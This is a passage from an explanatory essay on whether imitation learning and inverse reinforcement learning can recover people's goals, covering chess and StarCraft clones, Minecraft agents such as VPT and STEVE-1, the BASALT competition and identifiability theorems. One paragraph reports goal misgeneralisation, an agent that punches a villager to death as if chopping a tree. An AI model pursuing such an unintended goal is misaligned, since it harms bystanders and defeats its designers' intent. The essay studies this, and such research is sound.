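Mathieu and colleagues argue that cloned agents remain "ignorant about rewards" even when they receive the player's skill rating (MMR), and that their policy is "a smoothed version of all the policies" in the data. "All" is too strong if the network uses the rating at all, because the smoothing would then mainly cover players near the chosen rating. Sampling from that mixture could still break up plans, as it may in Go.

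StarCraft partly protects against this because a player's buildings reflect earlier decisions. Once a clone has built a factory for aircraft, the most similar situations in the recorded games come largely from players who wanted aircraft, so even a network with no memory can continue the plan. Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's cloned agents could build every unit in the game and played differently from one game to the next, so smoothing had not reduced them to a single compromise strategy.

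In one of Mathieu and colleagues' comparisons, closer imitation came with worse play. A clone with a type of memory called an LSTM matched the recorded actions more closely than the standard clone, which has no memory, but it won 70 percent of its games instead of 84 percent. A transformer with memory won 85 percent after the same amount of training and 89 percent after twice as much, so memory itself was not harmful.

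Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised the standard clone's win rate from 84 to 88 percent, as one would expect if some of its errors were scattered ones that a vote removes. Methods that used the results of the games to change the policy did better still. One of them, offline actor-critic, first trains the network to estimate the likely result V(s) from each situation s. In its simplest form, it then computes for each recorded action

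r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next situation and γ is a number slightly below 1. As in chess, the reward r is zero until the game ends. If the total is positive, the player's prospects improved after the action, and training makes that action more likely. If it is negative, training makes the action less likely.

This method won 93 percent of games at temperature 1 and 98 percent at 0.8. The researchers applied it only to the choice of what to do and how long to wait before acting again, and left the clone to choose the units and targets, so the improvement came from better decisions and timing. In a wider test against several agents, the method had an Elo rating of 1548, compared with 1380 for the plain clone. An agent that looked ahead using a learned model of the game did best, at 1578. By the Elo formula, that gives it an expected score of about 0.76 against the clone.

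The final AlphaStar scored 2968 in the same test after playing an enormous number of games against other agents. Its training differed in several ways, but the gap is so large that much of its ability must have come from that practice. None of the stronger methods had to infer that the players wanted to win, because the recorded results supplied that goal.

### Advice and plans in newer work

Białecki, Mastalerz and Zhou (2026), in *Play Like Champions*, used professional games to suggest what an amateur should do differently. They described each player's game with 196 numbers, mostly about the economy, and trained a network on 23,305 games to arrange these profiles so that winning and losing ones separate. For an amateur who lost, the system traces a path from their profile to a winning one and lists what changes along the way. In one version, the path ends at the average of the winning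 profiles most similar to the player's own, which should keep the advice close to how they already play.

This resembles correction, but the profiles describe the state of a player's economy, not what the player was trying to do with it. They also mix causes with effects. A large late-game income may help a player win, but a player who is already winning can also protect workers and expand more easily. Białecki and colleagues call the suggestions rough and advise readers to treat them as hypotheses.

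To check whether a method has found a player's plan, researchers would need games in which they know the plan in advance, which scripted programs could supply. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) trained a model to predict how a game will develop, using 100 games between a scripted agent and the game's built-in opponents. The scripted agent had 126 opening styles, and each built-in opponent used one of five, including an early rush and an air force. If such records included the style used, researchers could hide it from a plan-recovery method and count how often the method identified it correctly. They would also need to log any later change, because the scripted agent can switch strategies during a game.

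## What can be learned in Minecraft, where players want different things?

In chess and StarCraft, researchers can assume that nearly every player is trying to win. Players of Minecraft, a game of exploring and building in a world made of blocks, share no final goal. Defeating a monster called the Ender Dragon is an ending of sorts, but players can ignore it and build houses, explore caves or keep sheep instead.

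In Minecraft, the same action can be a mistake for one player and sensible for another. Pouring a bucket of water down a hillside is wasteful if the player needs the water later, but sensible if the player is building a waterfall. Walking past iron ore looks like a mistake if the player wants better tools, but not if the player is looking for a village. Grading an action in Minecraft therefore requires first deciding what it was for, whereas a chess engine can grade a move without this step because the rules fix the goal.

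Minecraft players have no common rating because they have no common goal. Two people who spend an hour in the same world don't produce a result from which to calculate one. Researchers could count diamonds, but that would rank a skilled builder below a clumsy miner. To give a model the player's rating, as they do with Maia-2, they would first have to choose a task to rate people on.

Voting is no longer justified either, because the players want different outcomes. If 60 out of 100 players chop down a tree and 40 walk on to look for a village, a model at low temperature will nearly always chop down the tree. This drops the less popular aim without correcting any mistake. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) warns that training on the general population will probably produce average behaviour, and an average over different aims may serve none of them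 well.

### Cloning from online videos

*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, from OpenAI (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), is the best-known attempt to clone Minecraft players. The internet has a vast amount of Minecraft footage, but the videos show only the screen, and cloning also requires the players' key presses and mouse movements.

The team first hired people to play while software recorded their inputs. They then trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. The model predicts what the player pressed at each moment from the frames before and after it. If the view rises in the next few frames, for example, the player probably pressed the jump key. The model correctly predicted 90.6 percent of key presses in recordings that were not used to train it.

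Next, the researchers collected about 270,000 hours of video using searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners". They filtered out segments with overlays, such as the player's face, and segments from other modes of the game. This left about 70,000 hours, and the inverse dynamics model filled in the missing inputs. They then trained a network with half a billion parameters to predict each action from the frames up to that point. The loss is the same as for cloning chess players, except that the actions are the inverse dynamics model's predictions.

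Baker and colleagues expected cloning to need far more data than inverse dynamics, because a clone has to "infer intent" from the past alone. An inverse dynamics model also sees what happens next, which removes most of the need to guess what a player is about to do. When the researchers trained both kinds of model on the same recordings, the inverse dynamics model needed roughly a hundredth as much data.

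The researchers then let the clone play in new worlds for an hour at a time, without giving it a task. It chopped down trees, hunted animals, took items from village chests and climbed by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under itself. It also made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, the workbenches players need to make most tools, per hour, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. A proficient player can make one in about 50 seconds.

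In chess, a gap this large would reflect competence, but in Minecraft it may partly reflect what people in the videos were doing. A player who already has a house and tools has little reason to make another table. The team supported this explanation by training the clone further on a subset of the same videos whose descriptions suggested a player starting a new world. The clone then made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks, but showed no new behaviours. The extra training may also have helped, and the clone still fell far short of the hired players.

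Fine-tuning on recordings of hired players who had ten minutes to build a simple house had a much larger effect. The clone began to make wooden and stone tools, and its output of crafting tables rose 213-fold. Starting from 0.19 an hour, that would be about 40 an hour, which is seven times the hired players' rate and far more than a house requires. The clone may have been repeating an early step of the task long after it stopped being useful.

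### Adding a reward

Baker and colleagues gave the clone a definite goal through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to earn more reward. They rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which takes proficient players more than 20 minutes to obtain. A network that started from random settings earned almost no reward. When training started from the clone fine-tuned on early-game videos, the resulting agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of ten-minute episodes, found diamonds in almost 20 percent and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. People with the same objective reached these three milestones in 57, 15 and 12 percent of episodes, respectively.

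The videos supplied skills that the agent would hardly ever have found by trial and error. The researchers supplied the goal and most of the plan, because their list of rewards followed the order in which players need the items. As with AlphaStar, the training also penalised departures from the cloned policy. Without that penalty, progress stopped after the first few items, probably because the agent lost later skills before it could use them.

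Even when the reward is known, it is hard to tell what goal the trained agent pursues. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) made a villager in brown clothes stand still under some leaves. In about 30 percent of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, as if chopping down a tree. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. But an agent that still sought wood and mistook the villager for a trunk would do the same, so the behaviour, like the beginner's lost queen, fits either a wrong goal or a mistake.

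Jucys and colleagues also gave the agent enough logs for a crafting table at the start of an episode. On the first try, it dropped them and went to look for trees, which suggests it was following a habit. But they needed over 500 more episodes to see this again, and in most of those the agent used the logs sensibly.

### When the outcome becomes the goal

Users also could not tell the original clone what to do. *STEVE-1*, by Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), addressed this with hindsight labelling, which treats a later state as the goal of the actions that led to it. The method splits a recording at random moments and labels the actions in each segment with what the screen showed at the end of it. If a segment ends with the player holding dirt, its actions become an example of how to get dirt. The label is a list of numbers from MineCLIP, a model that matches Minecraft videos with text.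 A small additional network turns a written instruction into a label of the same kind, so a user can type "get dirt".

Goals can be assigned to gameplay without asking the players what they wanted, even if they wanted nothing. More than a quarter of the training frames came from VPT agents that the researchers let play freely, sometimes wiping an agent's memory or turning it to face another way. The researchers assigned goals to these frames in the same way as to the human ones.

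Hindsight labelling treats whatever happened as the player's goal, so every player appears to succeed. For example, a player might set out for some trees, not notice a hole and fall into a cave. If the method picks the moment after the fall as the goal, every step towards the trees becomes an example of how to find a cave, and the data no longer show the original aim or the mistake. Similarly, a player who searches for wood and never finds any leaves no example of looking for wood.

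We can work out what a clone learns from such labels. By Bayes' rule, its probability for action a in situation s, given the goal g, is

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where P(g | s, a) is the chance that g follows the action. Imagine a spot with trees on one side and a dark opening in the rock on the other. Of the recorded players, 90 percent walk to the trees, and 5 percent of those fall into a cave. The other 10 percent enter the opening, which leads to a cave 80 percent of the time. The clone's probability of walking to the trees when asked to find a cave is then 0.045/(0.045 + 0.08), or 36 percent. A competent cave-hunter would always choose the opening.

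Lifshitz and colleagues found that their policy often ignored its instruction and did what VPT usually does. They corrected this with a technique from image generation called classifier-free guidance. From the frames so far, o, the network scores each action once with the goal label z, as f(o, z), and once without it, as f(o). The program then combines the two scores as

(1 + λ) f(o, z) − λ f(o)

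In the cave example, guidance raises P(g | s, a) to the power 1 + λ. With λ = 5, the chance of walking to the trees falls from 36 percent to less than one in a million. The real agent collected 15 times as much wood with guidance, and the best results came with λ between about 5 and 7.

Hindsight labels thus teach a network which actions lead to which outcomes. This is useful to someone who already has a goal, and guidance helps the network use it better, but we can infer little from it about what the recorded players wanted.

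STEVE-1 also did not learn plans from the labels. When the researchers asked it directly to build a tower or make wooden planks, it almost never succeeded. They had to work out the intermediate goals themselves. It built a tower half the time if they first asked for dirt, and made planks 70 percent of the time if they first asked for logs.

### Tasks that only people can judge

Another approach is to assign a task and have people judge how well an agent does it. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) proposed the BASALT competitions, which work this way. The organisers wanted an environment that doesn't reveal the goal. Minecraft reveals less than many Atari games, where an agent that plays badly soon dies, so even a program that seeks only novelty can achieve a high score.

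Entrants had to produce agents that could find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen two animals in a village, and build a house in the village's style. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task but no reward function. Judges read the task description, watched videos of two agents and chose the better one. The TrueSkill rating system, which resembles Elo but also estimates how uncertain each score is, turned these choices into scores.

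Each task had its own rating, and the ratings often differed in ways that a single competence level would have hidden. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the overall winner scored 2.81 for waterfalls but −0.23 for caves, where the runner-up scored 1.07.

The 2022 competition started from VPT, and its cloning baseline was VPT fine-tuned on recordings of the task. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reported the following scores, where higher is better.

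| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better human expert | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Other human expert | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

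Everyone in the baseline's training recordings was attempting the same task, so a mixture of aims can't explain its low scores. It may not have learned what the task required, or it may have lacked the skill to do it. GoUp's team supplied some knowledge of the task and some skill by training image detectors to recognise caves, animals and flat ground, and by writing scripts for steps such as building walls. Their success is only partly evidence that the baseline hadn't learned the goal.

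The judges' answers to specific questions help to separate the two. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from the competition, contains these answers for 3,049 comparisons. GoUp's agent created waterfalls nearly as often as the human experts did, but the judges faulted its choice of location and its photographs. An automatic check for flowing water would have missed these faults, because it would not have tested whether the result was scenic, as the task required. In the cave task, the agent went to places where caves were likely but struggled to find one. No learned agent beat the humans on any of the criteria.

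One team in 2021 tried to learn a reward function for these tasks. To save time, it generated its training comparisons automatically, always ranking human clips above agent clips and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these rankings with over 80 percent accuracy, but a model can learn to tell humans from agents without learning what makes a good waterfall. Shah and colleagues report that the reward model didn't visibly improve the agent.

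### Goals written in afterwards

The organisers of BASALT knew the goal because they had assigned it. *AceAction-5M* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds goals to existing recordings. The dataset covers 5,028 hours of human play in 42 games, including 113 hours of VPT's Minecraft footage. It describes the play at three levels: an overall instruction for the whole task, subgoals for its stages, and skill instructions for what the player is doing from moment to moment.

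A vision-language model writes these descriptions from the frames and the recorded inputs. It starts a new segment whenever the player's main objective appears to change, and combines neighbouring subgoals into an overall instruction. This should work better than choosing moments at random. For the player who fell into the cave, the model might well mark the walk to the trees as a separate subgoal. But another step in the process finds frames in which a player arrives at a recognisable place and labels the clips leading to them as trips to that place. This step could still label the fall as a successful trip to a cave.

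Two other models checked every description, and eight people then reviewed 500 of the recordings that had passed. The pass rate was 95.8 percent. The reviewers compared the labels with the footage and inputs, so a plausible but wrong account of the player's intention would also have passed. About 2,150 hours came from the company's own staff, and asking some of them what they were trying to do would have been an independent check.

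Researchers can also find structure in play without goal labels. In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) split recordings into visually similar stretches, then looked for recurring sequences, such as collecting wood and then making a workbench. They tested the method on VPT agents collecting stone and took reference labels from events such as changes in the agent's inventory. The method can find routines that many episodes share, but a routine can serve several aims, and an unsuccessful search may leave the inventory unchanged, so the labels may miss it.

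### The same aim by different means

A stricter test of whether a model has understood an aim is to remove the means the demonstrator used. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does this with robots. Each robot watches a video of a person doing a task, then attempts it in its own scene. If the person makes tea with a tea bag, the robot might find the same objects in the same places, the same objects rearranged, or loose tea leaves in place of the bag. At the hardest level there is only matcha powder, so the robot has to mix the tea instead of steeping it.

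Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four models on ten demonstrations per task and asked people to judge the results on real robots. Average success was 42 percent with both identical scenes and rearranged objects, and 39 percent with a different object of the same kind. It fell to 29 percent when the robot had to achieve the same goal in a different way.

Most of that last drop came from the best model, which went from 56 to 29 percent. The other three together fell only from about 33 to 29 percent. An unfamiliar object may also require movements that a robot performs badly, so some failures could occur even when the robot had identified the right aim.

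The models did worse on tasks they had not been trained on. In simulation, none of the 15 versions tested exceeded 13 percent, although the tasks were fairly simple. On real robots, the best model reached 29 percent according to the human judges. Zhou and colleagues doubt that larger datasets alone will lead models to imitate intentions, and they suggest methods that infer the goal explicitly. However, their largest training set had only 45 tasks, and the models that took the videos directly as input improved somewhat on unseen tasks as the set grew.

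### Did imitation fail to recover the goals?

By 2026, the most capable Minecraft agents received their goal in words. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four agents built on a general-purpose Google model a one-paragraph objective, to defeat the Ender Dragon, so the agents didn't have to infer what anyone wanted. They divided up the work, wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters, and succeeded after 27 hours and 605 deaths. The model's training data included a great deal about Minecraft, which let the agents work out the intermediate steps themselves. This was a single run on the Easy setting, and the agents read exact information about their surroundings instead of watching the screen.

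The move to stated goals doesn't prove that imitation had failed to recover players' goals. Baker and colleagues wanted to request specific tasks, and a clone has no input for such a request even if it has inferred what each recorded player was doing. Their clone may have learned more than its unprompted play revealed. That play stopped improving a third of the way through training, but versions from later in training kept getting better results after fine-tuning on house-building.

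A direct test would give players different secret instructions in identical worlds with identical items. Researchers could then check whether a probe can predict the instruction from a clone's activations before the player's actions make it obvious. The BASALT recordings come close to this test, with almost 14,000 videos of players whose task is known. But each task starts players with different items, such as a water bucket or fence posts, so a probe could identify the task from what the player is carrying.

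## Can goals and errors be told apart from behaviour alone?

In most of the experiments so far, the goal was already known from the rules of chess, the result of a StarCraft game, or the organisers of BASALT. Without that knowledge, a researcher might hope that enough recorded behaviour would reveal what people want. Christiano examined this hope by imagining perfect data, his complete lookup table of what a person would do. His "easy goal inference problem" is to use the table and unlimited computing power to find a reasonable description, even an approximate one, of what the person wants. The problem is easy only in that it removes the limits on data and computing power.

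A chess program that chose its moves from a table of how often the player makes each one would only mimic the player, losing its queen just as often. To do better on the player's behalf, it would also need a model of the player's mistakes, and predictive accuracy can't determine which model to choose. One model may treat the queen's capture on h7 as a mistake and another as what the player wanted, but if both give the move the same probability, they fit the games equally well.

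Sampling at a low temperature relies on the assumption that uncommon moves are mistakes, which is itself an error model, so it isn't the counterexample it may appear to be.

Christiano doubts that a better error model would be easy to find. He expects that describing how people fall short of fixed goals would be about as hard as describing their behaviour completely. Asking what the human brain is built to achieve doesn't help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what we mean by a person's values.

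### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann formalise a similar difficulty. They also assume that the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, so further observation adds nothing. A planner p and a reward function R explain the policy if p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, they choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. A beginner's games are therefore compatible with wanting to win, to lose or to put knights on white squares.

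Most of these combinations are silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann single out three "degenerate" pairs that are hard to exclude with a general principle. The first has a planner that follows a fixed habit and a reward of zero for everything. The second has a perfect planner and a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person did. The third has a planner that always picks the action with the lowest reward, and a reward of −1 for doing exactly what the person did.

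We can reverse the usual explanation in the same way. If −p is the planner that pursues the opposite of any reward it is given, then −p applied to −R produces the same moves as p applied to R. The table gives these explanations for a chess player and shows what a competent machine would do if it adopted the reward in each.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What the machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|
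| Ordinary | Pursues the goal with human errors | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | Play to win |
| Fixed habit | Plays the same moves whatever the goal | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Perfect obedience | Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for the player's own move, 0 for others | Copy the player, blunders included |
| Obedience reversed | Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the player's own move, 0 for others | Avoid the player's moves |
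| Ordinary reversed | Pursues the opposite of the goal with human errors | −1 for a win, +1 for a loss | Play to lose |

All five predict the same games. They differ only in what they recommend to someone who wants to help the player.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often use Occam's razor to choose between theories that fit the same data, preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any planner and reward that together explain a policy also generate it when the planner is applied to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program for the policy needs only a few extra lines to become a program for any of the three degenerate pairs, so these pairs are within a few lines of the simplest explanation.

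Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because one part of each degenerate pair is almost trivial.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the ordinary explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, and this is the weaker step in the argument. They argue that a full account of human bias must be detailed enough to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that thousands of years of work on human rationality have produced no simple method for separating goals from biases.

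These arguments show that the ordinary explanation is complicated, but they don't show that a shorter one exists. If people act on goals with limited reasoning, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain both the goals and the limits. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each adds something to the policy. This seems quite plausible for chess, where "try to win, but look only two moves ahead" is far shorter than a list of moves for every position.

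Even so, simplicity can't do much to rule out the reversed version of the ordinary explanation, which differs only by two minus signs. Whether a program that maximises is shorter than one that minimises may depend on the programming language, which is a poor basis for deciding whether a player hopes to win.

This argument doesn't undermine physics, even though we can divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in equally silly ways. Physicists mostly need their theories to predict experiments, and a wrong theory will eventually predict one incorrectly. No experiment on the player can rule out a pair this way, because the lookup table already contains every result and all the pairs agree with it.

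### The player who keeps the queen 70 percent of the time

A small example shows how little the moves settle. Suppose a player often reaches positions in which the queen is under attack. The player keeps it 70 percent of the time, which leaves a 0.6 chance of winning, and loses it 30 percent of the time, which leaves a 0.1 chance. A common model of imperfect choice, called Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(b × value), where b measures how reliably the player picks better options. If the value is the chance of winning, then

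P(keep) = exp(0.6b) / (exp(0.6b) + exp(0.1b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5b))

Setting this equal to 0.7 gives 0.5b = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847, so b is about 1.69. A player with b = 0 would choose at random, and one with b = 10 would keep the queen more than 99 percent of the time. On this reading, the player wants to win but is not very good at it.

Now suppose the player wants to lose. Ignoring draws, the chance of losing is 0.4 after keeping the queen and 0.9 after giving it up. The same formula then fits the same 70 percent when b is about −1.69. The negative value means that the player chooses the wrong option for their goal more often than they would by guessing at random.

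Observing more positions doesn't help tell the two players apart, because the formula depends only on b multiplied by the difference in value, and reversing the signs of both never changes a prediction. For example, if keeping the queen gave a 0.55 chance of winning and losing it gave 0.45, both players would keep it 54 percent of the time.

The other degenerate explanations also fit. One is a habit, with no goal, of keeping the queen seven times in ten. Another is a noisy version of perfect obedience, which Rawat and Rust (2026) give in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it, which is about −0.36 for keeping the queen and −1.20 for losing it. With b = 1, these rewards reproduce the 70 percent exactly. Rawat and Rust call this a "trivial estimator" because the same method would reproduce any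 percentages.

A machine that chooses for this player without information about which goal is right can't eliminate regret by hedging. Regret is the difference between the best result available and the result obtained, measured by the player's true goal. If the machine always keeps the queen, its regret is zero for a player who wants to win and 0.5 for one who wants to lose. If it tosses a coin, its regret is 0.25 for both. No strategy has a lower worst-case regret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever an agent does, some reward function gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret.

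*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the action that does best under the least favourable reward that fits the evidence. This is sensible when the remaining rewards mostly agree, but it protects against very little when they include a goal and its exact opposite.

### People do it by assuming a shared psychology

People nonetheless judge each other's goals all the time, and their judgments often agree. Almost anyone who knows chess and sees the beginner's queen take on h7 will conclude that the beginner wanted checkmate and overlooked the pawn on e4.

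Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and argue that it supports their conclusion. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions they did not get from the behaviour they are judging. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The success of human observers shows that suitable assumptions exist, but not how to write them down for a machine.

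The shared assumptions also fail in some cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices in a gambling puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Chess avoids much of this disagreement because a strong engine can identify the better move, though it can't determine whether the player was trying. A sandbagger who wants to avoid suspicion will keep the queen in most games and lose it believably in others, relying on spectators to assume honest effort.

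Asking players what they wanted is useful, but the theorem still applies, because their answers are also behaviour and would also appear in Christiano's table. Honest players and sandbaggers both say "I didn't see the pawn", and to believe one and not the other we need an assumption about when people tell the truth.

We can learn more about a person's goals by looking at how they reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who could beat her strong hand only with two particular cards but has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she is likely to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could see that she reasoned only from the cards and called when her chance of winning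 was above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

This evidence goes beyond behaviour, but someone still has to establish that a quantity in Alice's head stands for her chance of winning and not her chance of losing. The networks in earlier sections give even less direct evidence of players' goals, because they learned from players' moves and not from what went on in the players' heads.

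### How many assumptions would be enough?

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of normative assumptions. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. A learning program needs such assumptions in some form, even though they seem too obvious to write down. Gorman and Armstrong compare them to labels in a dataset and think writing a complete list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

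For chess, three assumptions are enough. The first is that players choose better options more often than worse ones, which makes b positive and rules out a player who is trying to lose and failing. The second is that players care about how the game ends and not about which moves they make, which rules out a reward for doing exactly what they did. The third is that they care about something, which rules out pure habit. Under these assumptions, we can infer from the 70 percent that the player prefers winning.

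The method depends most on the second assumption, which can be made only because chess has a small set of possible endings. Nobody has a similar list of outcomes for a Minecraft player, let alone for a person choosing where to live. The assumptions can also be false for a particular chess player. Someone who loves wild attacks cares about the moves as well as the result, and the method would count that preference as weakness.

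A program might instead learn the planner from data and need fewer assumptions from its designers. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this and found that learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the reward than relying on a wrong assumption about the person's biases. But the method had to replace exact planning with an approximation that a network could learn, and the loss from this was much larger than the gain. The abstract recommends combining flexible learning with what is already known about human bias. The result is consistent with the theorem, since a method that learns both the planner and the reward still needs some further information or assumption to identify the right pair.

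### Simple error models in narrow domains

Christiano concedes that goal inference works in sufficiently narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, as opposed to designing a city or running a company. Rawat and Rust describe a large success of this kind, in which Google used 110 million recorded trips to estimate how travellers weigh time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

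*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out mathematically how accurate the error model has to be, for several standard models. Assuming Boltzmann rationality reliably leads to a reward function with the right best actions if, and essentially only if, people choose the best action more often than any other in every situation. Under that condition, errors can be frequent overall and don't have to follow the Boltzmann formula.

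Getting the size of b wrong is even less serious. If we assumed that the queen's owner had b = 5, we would infer that keeping the queen was worth only 0.17 more than losing it, when the true difference is 0.5, but we would still get the order right. By contrast, a method that assumes perfect play, like the machine in Russell's example of the losing move, allows for no departures from it.

Maia-2's predictions indicate that weak chess players' most common move in some positions is a mistake, so these players don't meet Skalse and Abate's condition. A method that could assign any reward to any position would infer that they wanted to make the mistake.

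The method does better if it can assign rewards only to the results of games. Suppose a player keeps the queen 70 percent of the time in nine positions out of ten, but only 40 percent of the time in the tenth, which contains a trap. In every position, the chance of winning is 0.6 with the queen and 0.1 without it. From the trap alone, b would be about −0.81, and a method that required b to be positive would infer that the player wants to lose. Across all ten positions, the player keeps the queen 67 percent of the time, which gives b = 1.42. The method then correctly infers that the player wants to win, though it slightly underestimates how well the player handles the other nine positions. This works because a result is worth the same in every position, so good choices elsewhere outweigh the errors in the trap.

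Outside such favourable cases, researchers disagree about how much damage a slightly wrong error model does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny bias in behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof places the bias at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and they consider this unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they prove a reassuring result:

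average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and modelled behaviour

c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the assumed reward moves away from the best-fitting one. The condition roughly means that raising the reward for an option never makes a person stop choosing it and later return to it. In simple grid worlds and a lunar landing game, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model of the player did lead to small errors in the inferred reward.

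Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small error can in the worst case lead to a badly wrong goal. This happens when people are almost indifferent between options. If a player keeps the queen 51 percent of the time, an error of two percentage points can reverse the inferred preference, but at 70 percent it cannot. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such weak preferences may be rare, so the two sets of results are compatible.

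Neither result shows how to find a good error model. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a unique reward, and their bound depends on the difference between real behaviour and what the model predicts for the true reward. Nobody can measure that difference without already knowing what the person wants. The choice of error model matters in practice. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the wrong kind of error harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

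### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

Suppose that we knew exactly how a player turned goals into moves. Many reward functions would still fit. Rawat and Rust write the alternatives to a reward r as

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s is the current situation, a the action and s′ the situation that follows. The number β says how much the player values later rewards compared with immediate ones, and E takes the average over what might happen next. The function h can assign any number to each situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are.

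In chess, let h be 9 once the opponent's queen has been captured and return to 0 when the game ends. If the player values later rewards as much as immediate ones (β = 1), the new reward adds 9 points for capturing the queen and subtracts them after the last move. Every finished game has the same total as before, so the player behaves the same way. We therefore can't tell from the moves whether the player captured the queen only as a way to win or valued the capture itself and then lost the 9 points at the end.

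This becomes a problem when someone uses the inferred reward in a different setting. Suppose a program values each reward 1 percent less for every move it has to wait. If the game ends 30 moves after the capture, the 9 points taken back at the end count as only 6.7, leaving a net gain of 2.3. The difference between winning and losing, +1 and −1, shrinks to about 1.5, so the program would take the queen even if that turned a win into a loss. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount, however small, can make rewards that once fitted equally well disagree as much as two rewards can.

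A change of opponent can have a similar effect, because the opponent's replies are part of the player's environment. If half of opponents fall into a trap, a reward of +1 when it works and −1 when it fails averages zero, so adding it to the player's goal changes nothing. Against stronger opponents who fall for the trap only a tenth of the time, the same reward averages −0.8 and discourages the move. A reward inferred from games against weak opponents can therefore be misleading against strong ones.

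Seeing the same player in several environments reduces this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward, apart from an added constant. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies the idea to two-player games, where a learner can create different environments by changing its own strategy, then observe how the other player responds. But such methods only work if the planner is known. Changing the opponent would never distinguish the player with b = 1.69 who wants to win from the one with b = −1.69 who wants to lose.

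The player's beliefs are uncertain as well. The beginner who took on h7 may have wrongly believed that the bishop's diagonal was open, and the move would have been sensible given that belief. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to an agent's picture of how the world works. Several pictures can fit the same past behaviour, so the paper examines what range of actions the agent might take in a new situation, without trying to decide which picture the agent holds.

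### What the rules of chess contribute

The rules of chess reduce all these uncertainties. They define the possible results, so a goal can be described with a few numbers instead of one for every position. They also determine which position each move leads to and make checkmate the objective. If we assume that the player shares this objective, the 70 percent measures only competence, and b is 1.69.

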